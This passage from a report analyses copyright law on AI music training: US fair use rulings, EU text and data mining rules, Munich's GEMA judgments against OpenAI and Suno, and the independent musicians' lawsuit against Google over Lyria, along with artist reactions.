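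US law protects a sound recording less than a composition. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a recording cannot stop someone from imitating it, however closely, if the new recording consists entirely of independently made sounds. A band may copy the drum sound, guitar tone and singing style of a hit record, as long as it plays everything itself and has any permission it needs for the composition. The rule does not cover sampling, which reuses the original sounds.

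A label that owns only recordings would struggle to win a copyright claim over a Lyria track that merely sounds like one of its singers, although some states separately protect a singer's voice. The label's best argument would be that the track's sounds are not independent of its recordings. Lyria builds audio from noise and does not paste in samples, but if the model had memorised a recording closely enough to regenerate it, a court might not see the result as a new performance.

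The rule allowing imitations does not excuse the copying needed for training, but Google could use it when arguing about market harm, the fourth fair-use factor. If Congress chose to allow imitations, it is odd to count competition from lawful imitations against the company that makes them. The labels could reply that Congress was thinking of musicians in a studio, and that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the copying done for training.

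Songwriters are in a stronger position than labels because a track that repeats a songwriter's melody can infringe the composition even if every sound in the track is new.

### The book rulings and the first appeal

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on whether training a language model on books was fair use. The defendants, Anthropic and Meta, had both downloaded books from pirate libraries. Both judges found the training itself highly transformative.

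In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared Anthropic's model to a person who reads books and learns to write. He held that training the model and scanning printed books the company had bought were both fair use. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, even if the company later used some of them for training. Anthropic settled that part of the case for about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026).

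In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but only because the 13 authors who sued offered so little evidence of market harm. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that plaintiffs would often win by arguing market dilution. He thought dilution would hurt little-known writers more than famous ones, whose readers want a book by that author. Dilution would probably affect musicians in the same way.

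| Issue | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Was training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Pirated copies | Keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use | The downloading had to be judged by its purpose, which was training |
| Lost fees for training licences | Do not count as harm | Do not count as harm |
| Competition from new AI works | Does not count as harm | Could decide a case, given evidence |
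| Result | Anthropic won on training and settled over piracy | Meta won against these 13 authors |

Neither ruling binds other judges. They also don't cover the situation music companies complain about most, because neither group of authors showed that the model gave users close copies of their books. Alsup wrote that his case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing.

The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. The start-up Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held on 29 September that this was not fair use,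 because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

Ross's system only found passages in existing court decisions, so Google can say that Lyria is different because it makes new works. But a musician can point out that Google, like Ross, trained on a product to sell a substitute for it. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, presents the ruling as a warning to companies like Google. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. The decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in Illinois, where the musicians sued Google.

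### The pending US music cases

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 for training Claude on lyrics. The case covers hundreds of songs by artists including Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee heard the fair use arguments in California on 21 October 2026 and did not rule that day.

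Lee seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude as fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her questions suggest that she may treat new lyrics differently from reproduced ones. She does not appear to have ruled on fair use by early December.

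Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes a separate $3 billion suit that the publishers have brought against Anthropic over sheet music and songbooks. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs, apparently in that suit, but let the publishers amend them. The fair use dispute in the 2023 case remains open.

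A ruling on lyrics would be relevant to Lyria 3, which writes them, but would not cover melodies or recordings. The labels' litigation against Suno is much more relevant. Their original case, from June 2024, concerns 560 recordings. In September 2026, Universal and Sony sued again over Suno's v6 models. They argue that Suno, despite its new licences, found a roundabout way to train these models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

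The second suit covers another 60,202 recordings. In its answer of 20 October, reported in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admitted that it had built its models by showing a program millions of recordings and had taken training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading tool. It pleaded fair use.

Ten days later Suno asked the court to pause the new case until the judge rules on fair use in the first one. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno says the first case may also resolve whether the dilution argument holds and whether the law protects YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that hides the address of each media file. The deadline for motions that could decide the first case is 22 June 2027, so the first American fair use ruling on a music generator may be a long way off.

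### Text and data mining in the European Union

The EU has no general fair use rule. A 2019 directive instead lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining. The directive's definition of such mining, quoted in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026), covers automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations.

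The company must have lawful access to the work and may keep its copies only as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For works publicly available online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to reserve that right. If a musician does nothing, her songs are therefore open to mining, whereas in the United States the company has to justify its copying whether or not she objected.

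Opting out is difficult in practice. Maya can put a reservation in the code of her website, but her song may also be on YouTube, in a fan's video and on a dozen streaming services. Courts are still working out what form a reservation must take. Bristows reports that a Hamburg court accepted in 2024 that the exception can cover assembling a dataset, but interpreted machine-readable reservations in a way that favours rights holders. A photographer had brought the case against the dataset maker LAION, and a higher court upheld the ruling in December 2025.

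The EU's highest court has not decided whether the exception covers training a generative model. It could do so in *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher says that Google used its news articles to train and run Gemini. In an opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

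Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He concluded that training a language model involves reproducing works, but neither conflicts with their normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms rights holders. *In Like Company v Google* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, interprets him as saying that the exception generally covers training. If the court agrees, Google would also have a good argument for the analysis stage of Lyria's training, though a music generator may compete with its sources more directly than a chatbot.

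### The Munich rulings on memorisation

A regional court in Munich has twice ruled for GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and publishers, against an AI company. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in November 2025, it found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It based this finding on ChatGPT's reproduction of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model and held that the text and data mining exception did not cover them, since it allows the copying needed for analysis but not the storage of whole works. The court also made providers responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*. The case is under appeal.

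In *GEMA v. Suno*, decided on 31 July 2026, GEMA sued over six musical compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", but not their recordings, as Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes. Nobody disputed that Suno had trained its v3.5 and v4 models on these songs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

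GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated the same prompt until the output resembled the song, which took 176 attempts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between four and 14 for each of the others, PPC Land reports. The judges compared the music themselves, refused to appoint an expert, and concluded that the models had memorised all six compositions. They rejected Suno's argument that its models contain only statistical patterns, and said the songs were stored much as in an MP3 file, which also discards detail but still contains the song.

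Results that took four or eight attempts are strong evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce the right melody for a title that quickly by chance. A match on the 176th attempt is weaker evidence, because picking the best of many versions makes some resemblance more likely. The lyrics also suggest a rhythm. But the court could rely on the pattern across all six songs and on the undisputed fact that Suno had trained on them.

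The court rejected the exception for two reasons. As in the OpenAI case, it held that keeping a work in the model is not analysis. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Suno also lacked lawful access, because it had ripped the audio from YouTube and bypassed the rolling cipher. The court found that YouTube had used the cipher, its robots.txt file and a ban on scraping in its terms to reserve the right to mine its content.

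Suno had trained its models in the United States, where German copyright law does not apply. A German law lets collecting societies bring related claims against the same infringer in one court, which gave the Munich court jurisdiction over the American copying. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, other rights holders, such as labels, cannot use this route. EU rules on cross-border disputes required the judges to apply US law to the American copying, so they studied the US statute and cases and decided the fair use question themselves.

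The judges found that all four factors went against Suno. They distinguished the Anthropic and Meta rulings because GEMA had shown outputs that closely resembled the originals. On market harm, they noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, so even one close copy in every 176 prompts would have a significant effect. That calculation assumes ordinary users write prompts as GEMA did, with the title and full lyrics of a famous song. Some do, since the court found YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, but most probably do not.

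The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States and to stop offering models in Germany that contain them. The judgment can be appealed and does not bind American courts. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the judgment as confirming that AI companies need GEMA's licence even under US law. This overstates the ruling, because the judges wrote that "not all models memorize their training data" and rejected fair use only in this specific case.

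### The United Kingdom

British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so Google could not use that exception to train a commercial generator in the UK. But the limit matters little if the training takes place abroad. Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly failed because the training took place outside the UK, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

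In November 2025 the High Court also found that Stable Diffusion's weights do not contain copies of the training images. The Munich court found the opposite about Suno, though the two courts examined different models and different evidence. To use the Munich reasoning against Lyria, a British musician would have to show that the model had memorised particular songs, and then persuade an English court to treat the weights as a copy.

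### Why Google has not yet argued fair use

Google's June 2026 motion to dismiss relies on the YouTube licence and on alleged defects in the musicians' complaint. It has no section on fair use. Google calls Lyria a "transformative tool" that opens the recording studio to millions of people, which sounds like the start of a fair use argument, but does not discuss the four fair use factors.

Google may still raise fair use as a defence. A defendant normally does so in its formal answer to the complaint, which comes after the court has ruled on a motion to dismiss. Fair use usually depends on evidence about what the company copied, what the model produces and how sales have changed, and a court does not weigh evidence on a motion to dismiss. The courts in the Anthropic, Meta and Ross cases all decided fair use at summary judgment, a later stage when the judge has the evidence but no trial has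 taken place.

In exceptional cases, courts dismiss a copyright claim early because they find fair use. Google cites one such case, *Brownmark Films v. Comedy Partners* (2012), for a different point. The appeals court that covers Illinois upheld the early dismissal of a claim over a *South Park* parody of a music video, because the judges could recognise fair use by comparing the two videos. A court cannot judge Lyria's training that way because the training data is secret.

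To argue fair use in detail, Google would probably have to explain what it copied and why, as Suno has begun to do. Google may never have to give that explanation if the court accepts the licence argument.

### What these rules would mean for Lyria

In the United States, Google would have a good fair use defence if Lyria's output does not resemble particular songs and the musicians cannot prove lost sales. Under Alsup's reasoning it would probably win, but under Chhabria's it could lose if the musicians proved lost sales. Because Lyria is trained on music and generates music, the argument that it competes with its training data is stronger than it was for the models trained on books.

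Google has a stronger position than Suno on how it got the recordings because it owns YouTube and did not need to bypass YouTube's rolling cipher to copy an upload. The musicians accuse Google of breaking access controls, and Google replies that they gave it access themselves. That reply does not cover a song that a fan uploaded without permission. A court might treat such a song more like Anthropic's pirated books, although Google, unlike Anthropic, did not seek out a pirate library.

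In the EU, Google's control of YouTube could also satisfy the lawful-access requirement, at least for authorised uploads. YouTube's ban on scraping is aimed at outsiders, so reading it as a reservation of rights against Google would be strange. A musician's or label's own reservation would be a more serious obstacle. Sony sent its 2024 letter opting out of AI training directly to Google, though a court would have to decide whether a letter is an appropriate way to reserve rights in online music.

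Memorisation is the greater risk for Google in Germany. If Lyria had memorised GEMA's songs as Suno's models did, the Munich court would probably find infringement even if Google had obtained every recording lawfully, unless a licence covered the copies in the model. A low overall rate of memorisation, like the one Google measured in MusicLM, would not be a defence, since GEMA won with six songs.

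The Next Web reports that Lyria 3.5 blocks requests for copyrighted lyrics and particular artists' voices, and says the blocked material is close to what the court held Suno liable for. The comparison is only partly right, because the case was about melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, not voices. But GEMA put the original lyrics in every prompt, so a working lyrics filter would block those prompts. The filter would reduce the number of infringing tracks, but any memorised songs would remain in the model, and the Munich court treats their presence there as itself an infringement.

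## The independent musicians' lawsuit against Google

Sam Kogon, a singer and songwriter from New York, and ten other plaintiffs sued Google in the federal court in Chicago on 6 March 2026. They filed 16 days after Google launched Lyria 3 and 19 days before it launched Lyria 3 Pro, so their *Complaint* concerns the first model and what Google said about it in February. The *Complaint* includes the words "a right to use", which a Google spokesperson gave the press on the day Lyria 3 launched. By the time Google published the rights statement in its own announcement in March, the musicians had told the court that it was false.

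### The musicians and the proposed class

The plaintiffs are ten people and one company. David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter, writes and sings for the R&B band Attack the Sound, whose company is also a plaintiff. Stan and James Burjek, a father and son, record folk rock at home in Shorewood, Illinois. Four other plaintiffs play in the band Directrix. Michael Mell is a songwriter and producer in Atlanta. Magnus Fiennes has composed more than 240 hours of music, including the score of the BBC series *Death in Paradise*, to which Kogon has also contributed. Both men earn money by licensing music for film and television.

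Some of the musicians had sued AI companies before. Bloomberg Law counts Google as the group's fourth target. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI lawsuits, lists earlier cases against Suno, Kunlun and Uncharted Labs, the company behind Udio.

The musicians want to represent a class, so that a judgment would also cover other people in the same position. They describe its members mostly as "independent artists", but their definition includes estates, independent labels and "other persons" who own exclusive rights in music. Two of the subclasses cover compositions and are open to any owner, so a major publisher could qualify under the literal wording. The court has not yet approved any class.

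The class definitions exclude works for which Google has a written agreement that "expressly authorized" training. A label that signed such an agreement would be outside the class, but a musician who only accepted YouTube's terms, which do not mention AI, could be included.

The musicians make 16 claims. The table groups the main ones and leaves out the licence defence, which Google raises against nearly all of them.

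| Claim | What the musicians allege | Google's other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | Google copied their recordings, lyrics and compositions for training | Mell and Directrix had not registered their works |
| Copyright information | Google removed names and codes from songs, and credits users as the creators of Lyria tracks | The musicians identify no removed information and no harm |
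| Access controls | Google got around the encryption on services such as Spotify | They gave Google access through YouTube |
| Users' infringement | Google helps users make infringing tracks and profits from them | They identify no such track, and Google did not encourage infringement |
| False endorsement | Listeners may think an artist approved a Lyria track | The plaintiffs are not well known enough, and no listener was confused |
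| False advertising | Google misled customers about sourcing, originality and filtering | No customer was deceived, and the statements cost the musicians no sales |
| Voiceprints | Google measured singers' voices without written consent | They identify no measurement that could identify a singer |
| Publicity rights | Google used singers' voices for commercial purposes | It did not use the voices to advertise anything |

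The musicians ask for up to $150,000 per registered work if the infringement was wilful. They also want the court to order Google to destroy the datasets containing their music and, if necessary, to delete or change the models' weights.

### What the musicians can document

The musicians have good evidence that Google has used music from YouTube in its research. Besides the MuLan and MusicLM papers, they cite MusicCaps, a set of 5,521 ten-second clips that Google published with MusicLM. Professional musicians wrote the descriptions of the clips. Google distributes the set as a list of YouTube videos and times, so researchers have to download the videos themselves.

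None of this shows which songs Google used for Lyria 3. The musicians allege only "on information and belief" that it used theirs. They infer this from their claims that their songs were on YouTube, that Google collected tens of millions of music videos, and that it offered artists no way to opt out. This makes it likely that Google copied many independent musicians' songs, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular song.

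The dates are also a problem for some plaintiffs. The musicians state that their works were on YouTube when Google compiled the datasets in its papers. But Google published the MuLan paper in August 2022 and the MusicLM paper in January 2023, before Directrix released *The Whale Album* in March 2023 and the Burjeks released *This Road* that May. Those albums came out too late to be in either dataset, although Google could have collected them afterwards for Lyria 3. The songs Kogon released in 2015 and 2016 are old enough to be in both.

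Mell's position is also unclear because the musicians list Spotify, Apple Music and other services that carry his releases, but not YouTube, although they say elsewhere that all the plaintiffs' works are on YouTube. If his songs were never on YouTube, he would have less reason to think that Google copied them, but Google could not rely on a YouTube licence for them either.

The musicians state as a fact that Google trained Lyria 3 on "tens of millions of copyrighted recordings", but cite no source for that number. They allege only on information and belief that Google gave copies of their recordings to outside contractors who labelled and tested the data.

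Google calls the claim that it trained on these musicians' works a hypothesis, but does not separately argue that the direct copying claims should be dismissed for that reason. Its specific arguments against those claims are the licence and the missing registrations. So if Judge Sunil Harjani rejects the licence argument for now, the copying claims of Kogon, Woulard, the Burjeks and Fiennes will probably survive.

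Google has won on a similar point before. In September 2025, a judge in California dismissed claims about ten of its AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The judge let other infringement claims proceed. The ruling shows a weakness in the musicians' case, because their best documents concern MuLan and MusicLM, not Lyria 3.

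### The false advertising claim

The false advertising claim is the most direct challenge to the rights statement. The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets a business sue a competitor over false or misleading advertising. The musicians say they compete with Google to supply music for advertisements, games and podcasts, and that Google won customers by misdescribing Lyria.

The musicians object to Google's statement that it was "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" and trained only on music it had a right to use. They also object to its statement that Lyria 3 is "designed for original expression, not for mimicking existing artists", and to its description of the output filters.

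In the *Complaint*, the musicians argue that no terms of service or partner agreement allowed Google to copy their works for training. They do not address "applicable law" at that point, although Google named it as another source of its rights. Google's statement about its rights would be true if the training was fair use, even if no contract covered it.

The court would therefore have to settle much of the copyright dispute before it could decide whether the statement was false. Google similarly argues that federal copyright law displaces a related claim under Illinois consumer law, because whether its material was "authorized" is a copyright question. A court might also treat "a right to use" as an opinion about unsettled law, which is hard to prove false. Google does not make that argument in its memorandum.

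The musicians' claim about the filters is weaker. They say Google gave customers the impression that it "meaningfully vets" tracks for rights conflicts, but that phrase is the musicians' own, and Google had conceded that its approach might not be foolproof.

The musicians also accuse Google of misleading customers by leaving out whose works it copied. A company choosing between Lyria and a licensed track might well want to know this, because it affects the legal risk.

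Google's main defence is that its statements did not cause the musicians' losses. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Lexmark v. Static Control*, plaintiffs must show that the deception itself led customers to take their business elsewhere. For example, if a podcaster generated a track with Lyria instead of licensing one from Kogon, Kogon would have to show that the podcaster did so because of what Google had said about rights or originality, and not simply to get free music.

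The musicians do not name any customer who relied on the statements. They also stress that Lyria makes a usable track in seconds for free, which would be enough to make many customers switch. Google adds that this kind of claim resembles fraud, so the musicians must plead it in more detail. As it stands, the claim is likely to fail.

The musicians would have a better case if they focused on business customers. An advertising agency that fears a lawsuit might refuse to use Lyria without some assurance about the training data, so it could plausibly have chosen Lyria over a licensed track because of Google's rights statement.

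The musicians had to cite press reports for the words "a right to use", and a spokesperson's reply to a journalist may not count as advertising. Since they sued, Google has used the same words to promote a product in its March and April posts. The musicians could strengthen their claim by adding those posts to an amended complaint.

The claim has two advantages over the copyright claims. Members of its subclass must own music and have earned money in a market where Lyria competes, but Google need not have trained on their songs. The musicians also ask for corrective disclosures, so if they win, the court could order Google to qualify or explain the rights statement.

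### Infringing tracks and *Cox v. Sony*

The musicians do not identify any Lyria track that resembles one of their songs. They could have tried to generate one, since Lyria 3 was available for 16 days before they sued. GEMA later won its case against Suno with tracks it had generated that way.

The musicians do not need such a track to prove that Google copied their songs for training. But they also want to hold Google responsible for infringement by Lyria's users, and for that they must show that a user infringed.

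The Supreme Court made that claim harder to prove on 25 March, the day Google launched Lyria 3 Pro. In *Cox v. Sony*, music companies had sued the internet provider Cox over subscribers who pirated songs. The court held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

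The musicians had written their claim under a broader test. They argue that Google knew users could make infringing tracks and gave them the tools to do so. After *Cox*, that is not enough to support the claim, and the musicians do not allege that Google encouraged anyone to copy their songs.

Google has also used the ruling in a case brought by textbook publishers, who accuse it of running advertisements for pirated books. TorrentFreak's *Google Uses Cox Ruling to Kill Last Copyright Claim in Textbook* describes Google's attempt to end their remaining copyright claim. Google dropped another defence in that case after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026).

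Google's Lyria model generates the music itself, whereas Cox carried files that its subscribers chose. The musicians could argue that this makes Google a direct infringer, but they would still need an infringing track. The *Cox* ruling does not excuse a company's own copying, so it does not weaken the claims about training.

The musicians also accuse Google of vicarious infringement, which does not require intent. They must show that Google could control its users' infringement and profited directly from it. Google replies that controlling its own servers is not the same as controlling its users. That argument is less convincing for Lyria than for an internet provider, because Google can block a prompt or a finished track. But this claim also depends on an infringing track, and the musicians have not presented one.

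Google also relies on the rule that allows imitations of sound recordings, citing an October 2025 appeals ruling. The producer in that case had registered his recording of a beat but not the underlying composition, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Richardson v. Kharbouch* (2025). Kogon and the other plaintiffs say they own the rights to both their recordings and their compositions, so the rule would defeat only part of their claim.

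### Registration, missing names and access controls

In the United States, owners generally have to register a work with the Copyright Office before they can sue over it. Mell and the members of Directrix had not registered theirs when they sued, saying only that they had applied or soon would. Google has a strong argument on this point, but plaintiffs can usually fix the problem by registering and filing again.

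Late registration still limits what the musicians can recover. They accept that they cannot claim fixed statutory damages for some works that were unregistered when Google allegedly copied them. For those works, they would have to prove their actual losses or Google's profits from the copying. If a song earns a few dollars a month, the losses might not cover even a small legal bill.

The musicians also say that Google removed artist names, titles and identifying codes when it converted songs into training data. Federal law forbids this if the company knows, or has reason to know, that doing so will help or hide infringement. Google answers that the musicians do not specify which information it removed from which song. It also argues that the law covers only identical copies, and that tokens made from short clips are not identical to the recordings.

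For that argument, Google cites a 2024 ruling by a California judge in a case against the software site GitHub. An appeals court has since ruled in the case, and in October 2026 Anthropic relied on the appeals ruling when it asked a court to dismiss a BMG claim under the same statute, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). The appeals court covers the western states, so its decision does not bind the judge in Chicago.

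The musicians also allege that Google used artists' names as descriptions when it trained MuLan. If Google separated the names from the audio but kept them as text, it would be harder for the musicians to argue that Google removed them to hide whose music it was using.

The musicians' lawyers, Loevy & Loevy, made a different accusation in their press release, *Independent Musicians Sue Google Over Creation and Distribution of AI Music*. They said that Google "launders" AI tracks of their copyright identification through Content ID. The *Complaint* alleges that Google removed this information while preparing the training data and used Content ID as a source of music.

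The access-control claim is among the weakest. The musicians allege that Google or its suppliers bypassed the encryption on Spotify, Apple Music and similar services, but they identify no tool or supplier. They also argue that Google, unlike start-ups that "must scrape or stream-rip music", already had a huge collection on YouTube. If so, it had little reason to bypass the encryption on Spotify. Google's reply about YouTube access does not address the allegation about other services, but it does make that allegation less plausible.

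### Voiceprints and publicity rights

Seven plaintiffs who live in Illinois accuse Google of taking their voiceprints. They argue that Google could not have built a model that sings realistically without measuring and storing the features of individual voices. Illinois's biometric privacy law provides damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

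A model can learn how people sing from thousands of recordings without keeping a separate record that identifies each singer. Google says that the musicians' legal claim requires such a record and that they have not identified any step in training that creates one.

The musicians' best evidence is the privacy notice for ProducerAI, which says that voice features may involve extracting a "biometric voiceprint". Google says the notice concerns recordings that users upload to the service. The notice suggests that Google has technology for making voiceprints, but it does not show that Google used this technology on the training data.

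Google also points to Magenta RealTime, whose weights anyone can download, and says that the musicians have not found a voiceprint in them. This proves little about Lyria 3, because Google trained Magenta RealTime mostly on instrumental music.

Judge Harjani dismissed a comparable claim in *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a man said that X must have scanned his face when it turned an uploaded photo into a digital code. Harjani found that creating a code for a whole photo does not necessarily involve scanning a face. Google argues that a model trained on whole songs likewise does not necessarily contain voiceprints.

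Other musicians have had more success against Suno. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reported in November that a judge had refused to dismiss a suit involving Jason Isbell over voiceprints and likenesses, and that 16 artists, including The Chicks, had joined it. The decision shows that such claims can survive an early challenge, but it concerns another company and does not bind Harjani.

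The same seven people also sued under the Illinois Right of Publicity Act, which bars commercial use of a person's identity, including their voice, without consent. Google argues that the law applies only when a company uses the identity to help sell something. The appeals court for Illinois took that view in a case against Meta in May 2026. Training a paid product on a singer's voice may earn Google money, but it differs from putting the singer in an advertisement.

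Illinois also restricts AI imitations of a person's voice. To prove a violation, the musicians would need a Lyria track with a voice that a reasonable person would take for one of theirs, and they have not identified one. Their false endorsement claim has the same problem. Google also says they are not famous enough for listeners to assume they endorsed a track.

### Where the case stands

Judge Harjani received the case in March and scheduled a first hearing by telephone for 26 May, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Sunil R. Harjani assigned Kogon v. Google* (2026) reports. The parties filed their *Joint Initial Status Report* (2026) on 27 May, and Google moved to dismiss on 8 June. The musicians filed their opposition later that month, and Google replied in July.

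As of 5 December 2026, it appears that Harjani has not ruled on the motion and the musicians have not filed an amended complaint. He could dismiss some claims and keep others. Google wants him to dismiss all of them "with prejudice", which would stop the musicians from filing them again. Judges often give plaintiffs at least one chance to correct a complaint, and the musicians can fix several of the defects here, such as the missing registrations.

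### What discovery could reveal

If any claims survive, Google will have to file a written answer, in which it would normally have to admit or deny each remaining allegation, including that it trained on the plaintiffs' songs. Defendants may say they lack the knowledge to answer, but Google would find that hard to justify about its own training data. Suno's admission about taking audio from YouTube was in an answer of this kind.

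In discovery, each side would also have to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The musicians expect Google to have inventories of its datasets and logs of how each file entered its systems. The inventories could show whether Google used Kogon's 2024 single "America", and the logs could show whether the copy came from his own channel, a distributor, a fan's video or Content ID, and therefore which permission, if any, might cover it.

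Other records could show whether Google reused recordings from the first Lyria to train Lyria 3. The musicians could ask for any contracts covering their songs that Google calls partner agreements. They could also ask for internal emails about the rights statement, which might show which source of rights Google's lawyers had in mind for independent music.

The records may be hard to use. In the California case about Google's other AI models, the plaintiffs complained that the company's data lacked the metadata they needed to identify their works. Google replied that it had "gone above and beyond" its obligations, according to *Google AI Copyright Case Proceeds As Court Preps For AI Metadata* (Mealey's, 2025). With music, Google could make up for missing metadata by running the training audio through Content ID, if it kept the audio.

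The public might still learn little, because courts often let companies keep commercial documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone quotes them in a public filing. Harjani could also limit early discovery to the 11 plaintiffs' own works, in which case other musicians would not know whether Google had used theirs.

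## How artists and industry groups responded

Outside court, most criticism of Google's wording has come from music journalists. The well-known musicians who have commented on Lyria mostly work with Google and have talked about making music with Lyria. Trade bodies and campaigners have mainly opposed Suno or unlicensed training in general.

### Musicians who work with Google

Google DeepMind published comments from four musicians in April 2025, when it added Lyria 2 to the Music AI Sandbox (*Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access*, 2025). Other musicians used Lyria around the launches of Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro.

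| Musician | Tool and date of the report | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Isabella Kensington | Music AI Sandbox, April 2025 | Explored production ideas with Extend, a feature that continues a piece of music |
| The Range | Music AI Sandbox, April 2025 | Used Extend to get past writer's block |
| Adrie | Music AI Sandbox, April 2025 | Experimented with rhythms and sounds |
| Sidecar Tommy | Music AI Sandbox, April 2025 | Uploaded a melody and developed orchestral arrangements from it |
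| Wyclef Jean | Lyria and the Sandbox, February 2026 | Used them while developing the song "Back From Abu Dhabi" |
| Yung Spielburg | Lyria, March 2026 | Created new instrumental sounds for the film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* |
| François K | Lyria 3, March 2026 | Worked on a song in several rounds |

They don't discuss training data in their published comments. We can infer little about their views from this, because companies choose such comments to promote a product, and Google may never have asked them about the subject. Google DeepMind gives no comment from Spielburg, only its own description of his work, in which it says the sounds would have been impossible to make any other way.

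Adrie expressed the most doubt, mentioning "mixed feelings about AI", but went on to discuss creativity and the need for a human touch. The Range compared the Sandbox to "an infinite sample library". Musicians who sample a record normally have to identify its owners and get their permission. With a generated sound, they can't tell whose recordings the model learned from.

François K addressed a different criticism, that AI music takes no effort. Music Business Worldwide quotes him as saying that his work with AI "never boils down to 'one-button-click' prompting". He also praised the sound quality of Lyria 3.

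Powered by AI's *Music generator ProducerAI joins Google Labs* says Jean used Lyria 3. But Roman says only that Jean used Lyria and that such collaborations helped to develop Lyria 3, so he may have used an earlier version.

One musician, Seth Forsgren, has written about the training data, but as a Google employee. He started ProducerAI with his bandmates and now manages it at Google under the name Flow Music. In May 2026, he repeated the rights statement when he announced the partnership with Believe.

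### Criticism of the first Lyria

Ed Newton-Rex wrote a detailed criticism of Google's approach two years before Lyria 3. He runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that respect musicians' rights in their training. In November 2023 he announced he was leaving Stability AI over its view that training on copyrighted works is fair use.

In February 2024, Newton-Rex responded to Billboard's report that Google had trained a model on major-label recordings before approaching their owners. In *Google was once at the vanguard of ethical AI music development*, he recalled that Magenta, Google's older research project, had used out-of-copyright classical music and datasets it had commissioned. He wrote that if Billboard was right, Google had reversed its approach.

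He objected to asking "for forgiveness, not permission" because it weakens owners' negotiating position. Google had already shown Lyria to the public, so an owner who refused a licence would be denying people something Google had promised them. He also wondered whether Google had retrained the model without the music of owners who refused, a question that also applies to Lyria 3.

Newton-Rex thought the most likely reason for the change was that Google had seen other developers training on copyrighted work "and getting away with it (for now)". He was guessing, although he knew several members of the early Magenta team. He also conceded that Google was "not the worst offender", because it was making some effort to get licences before releasing its model widely.

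His argument depends on Billboard's anonymous sources, and his organisation certifies some of Google's competitors. Magenta later used stock music on undisclosed terms, which suggests that some of the older approach continued.

### Reactions to Lyria 3

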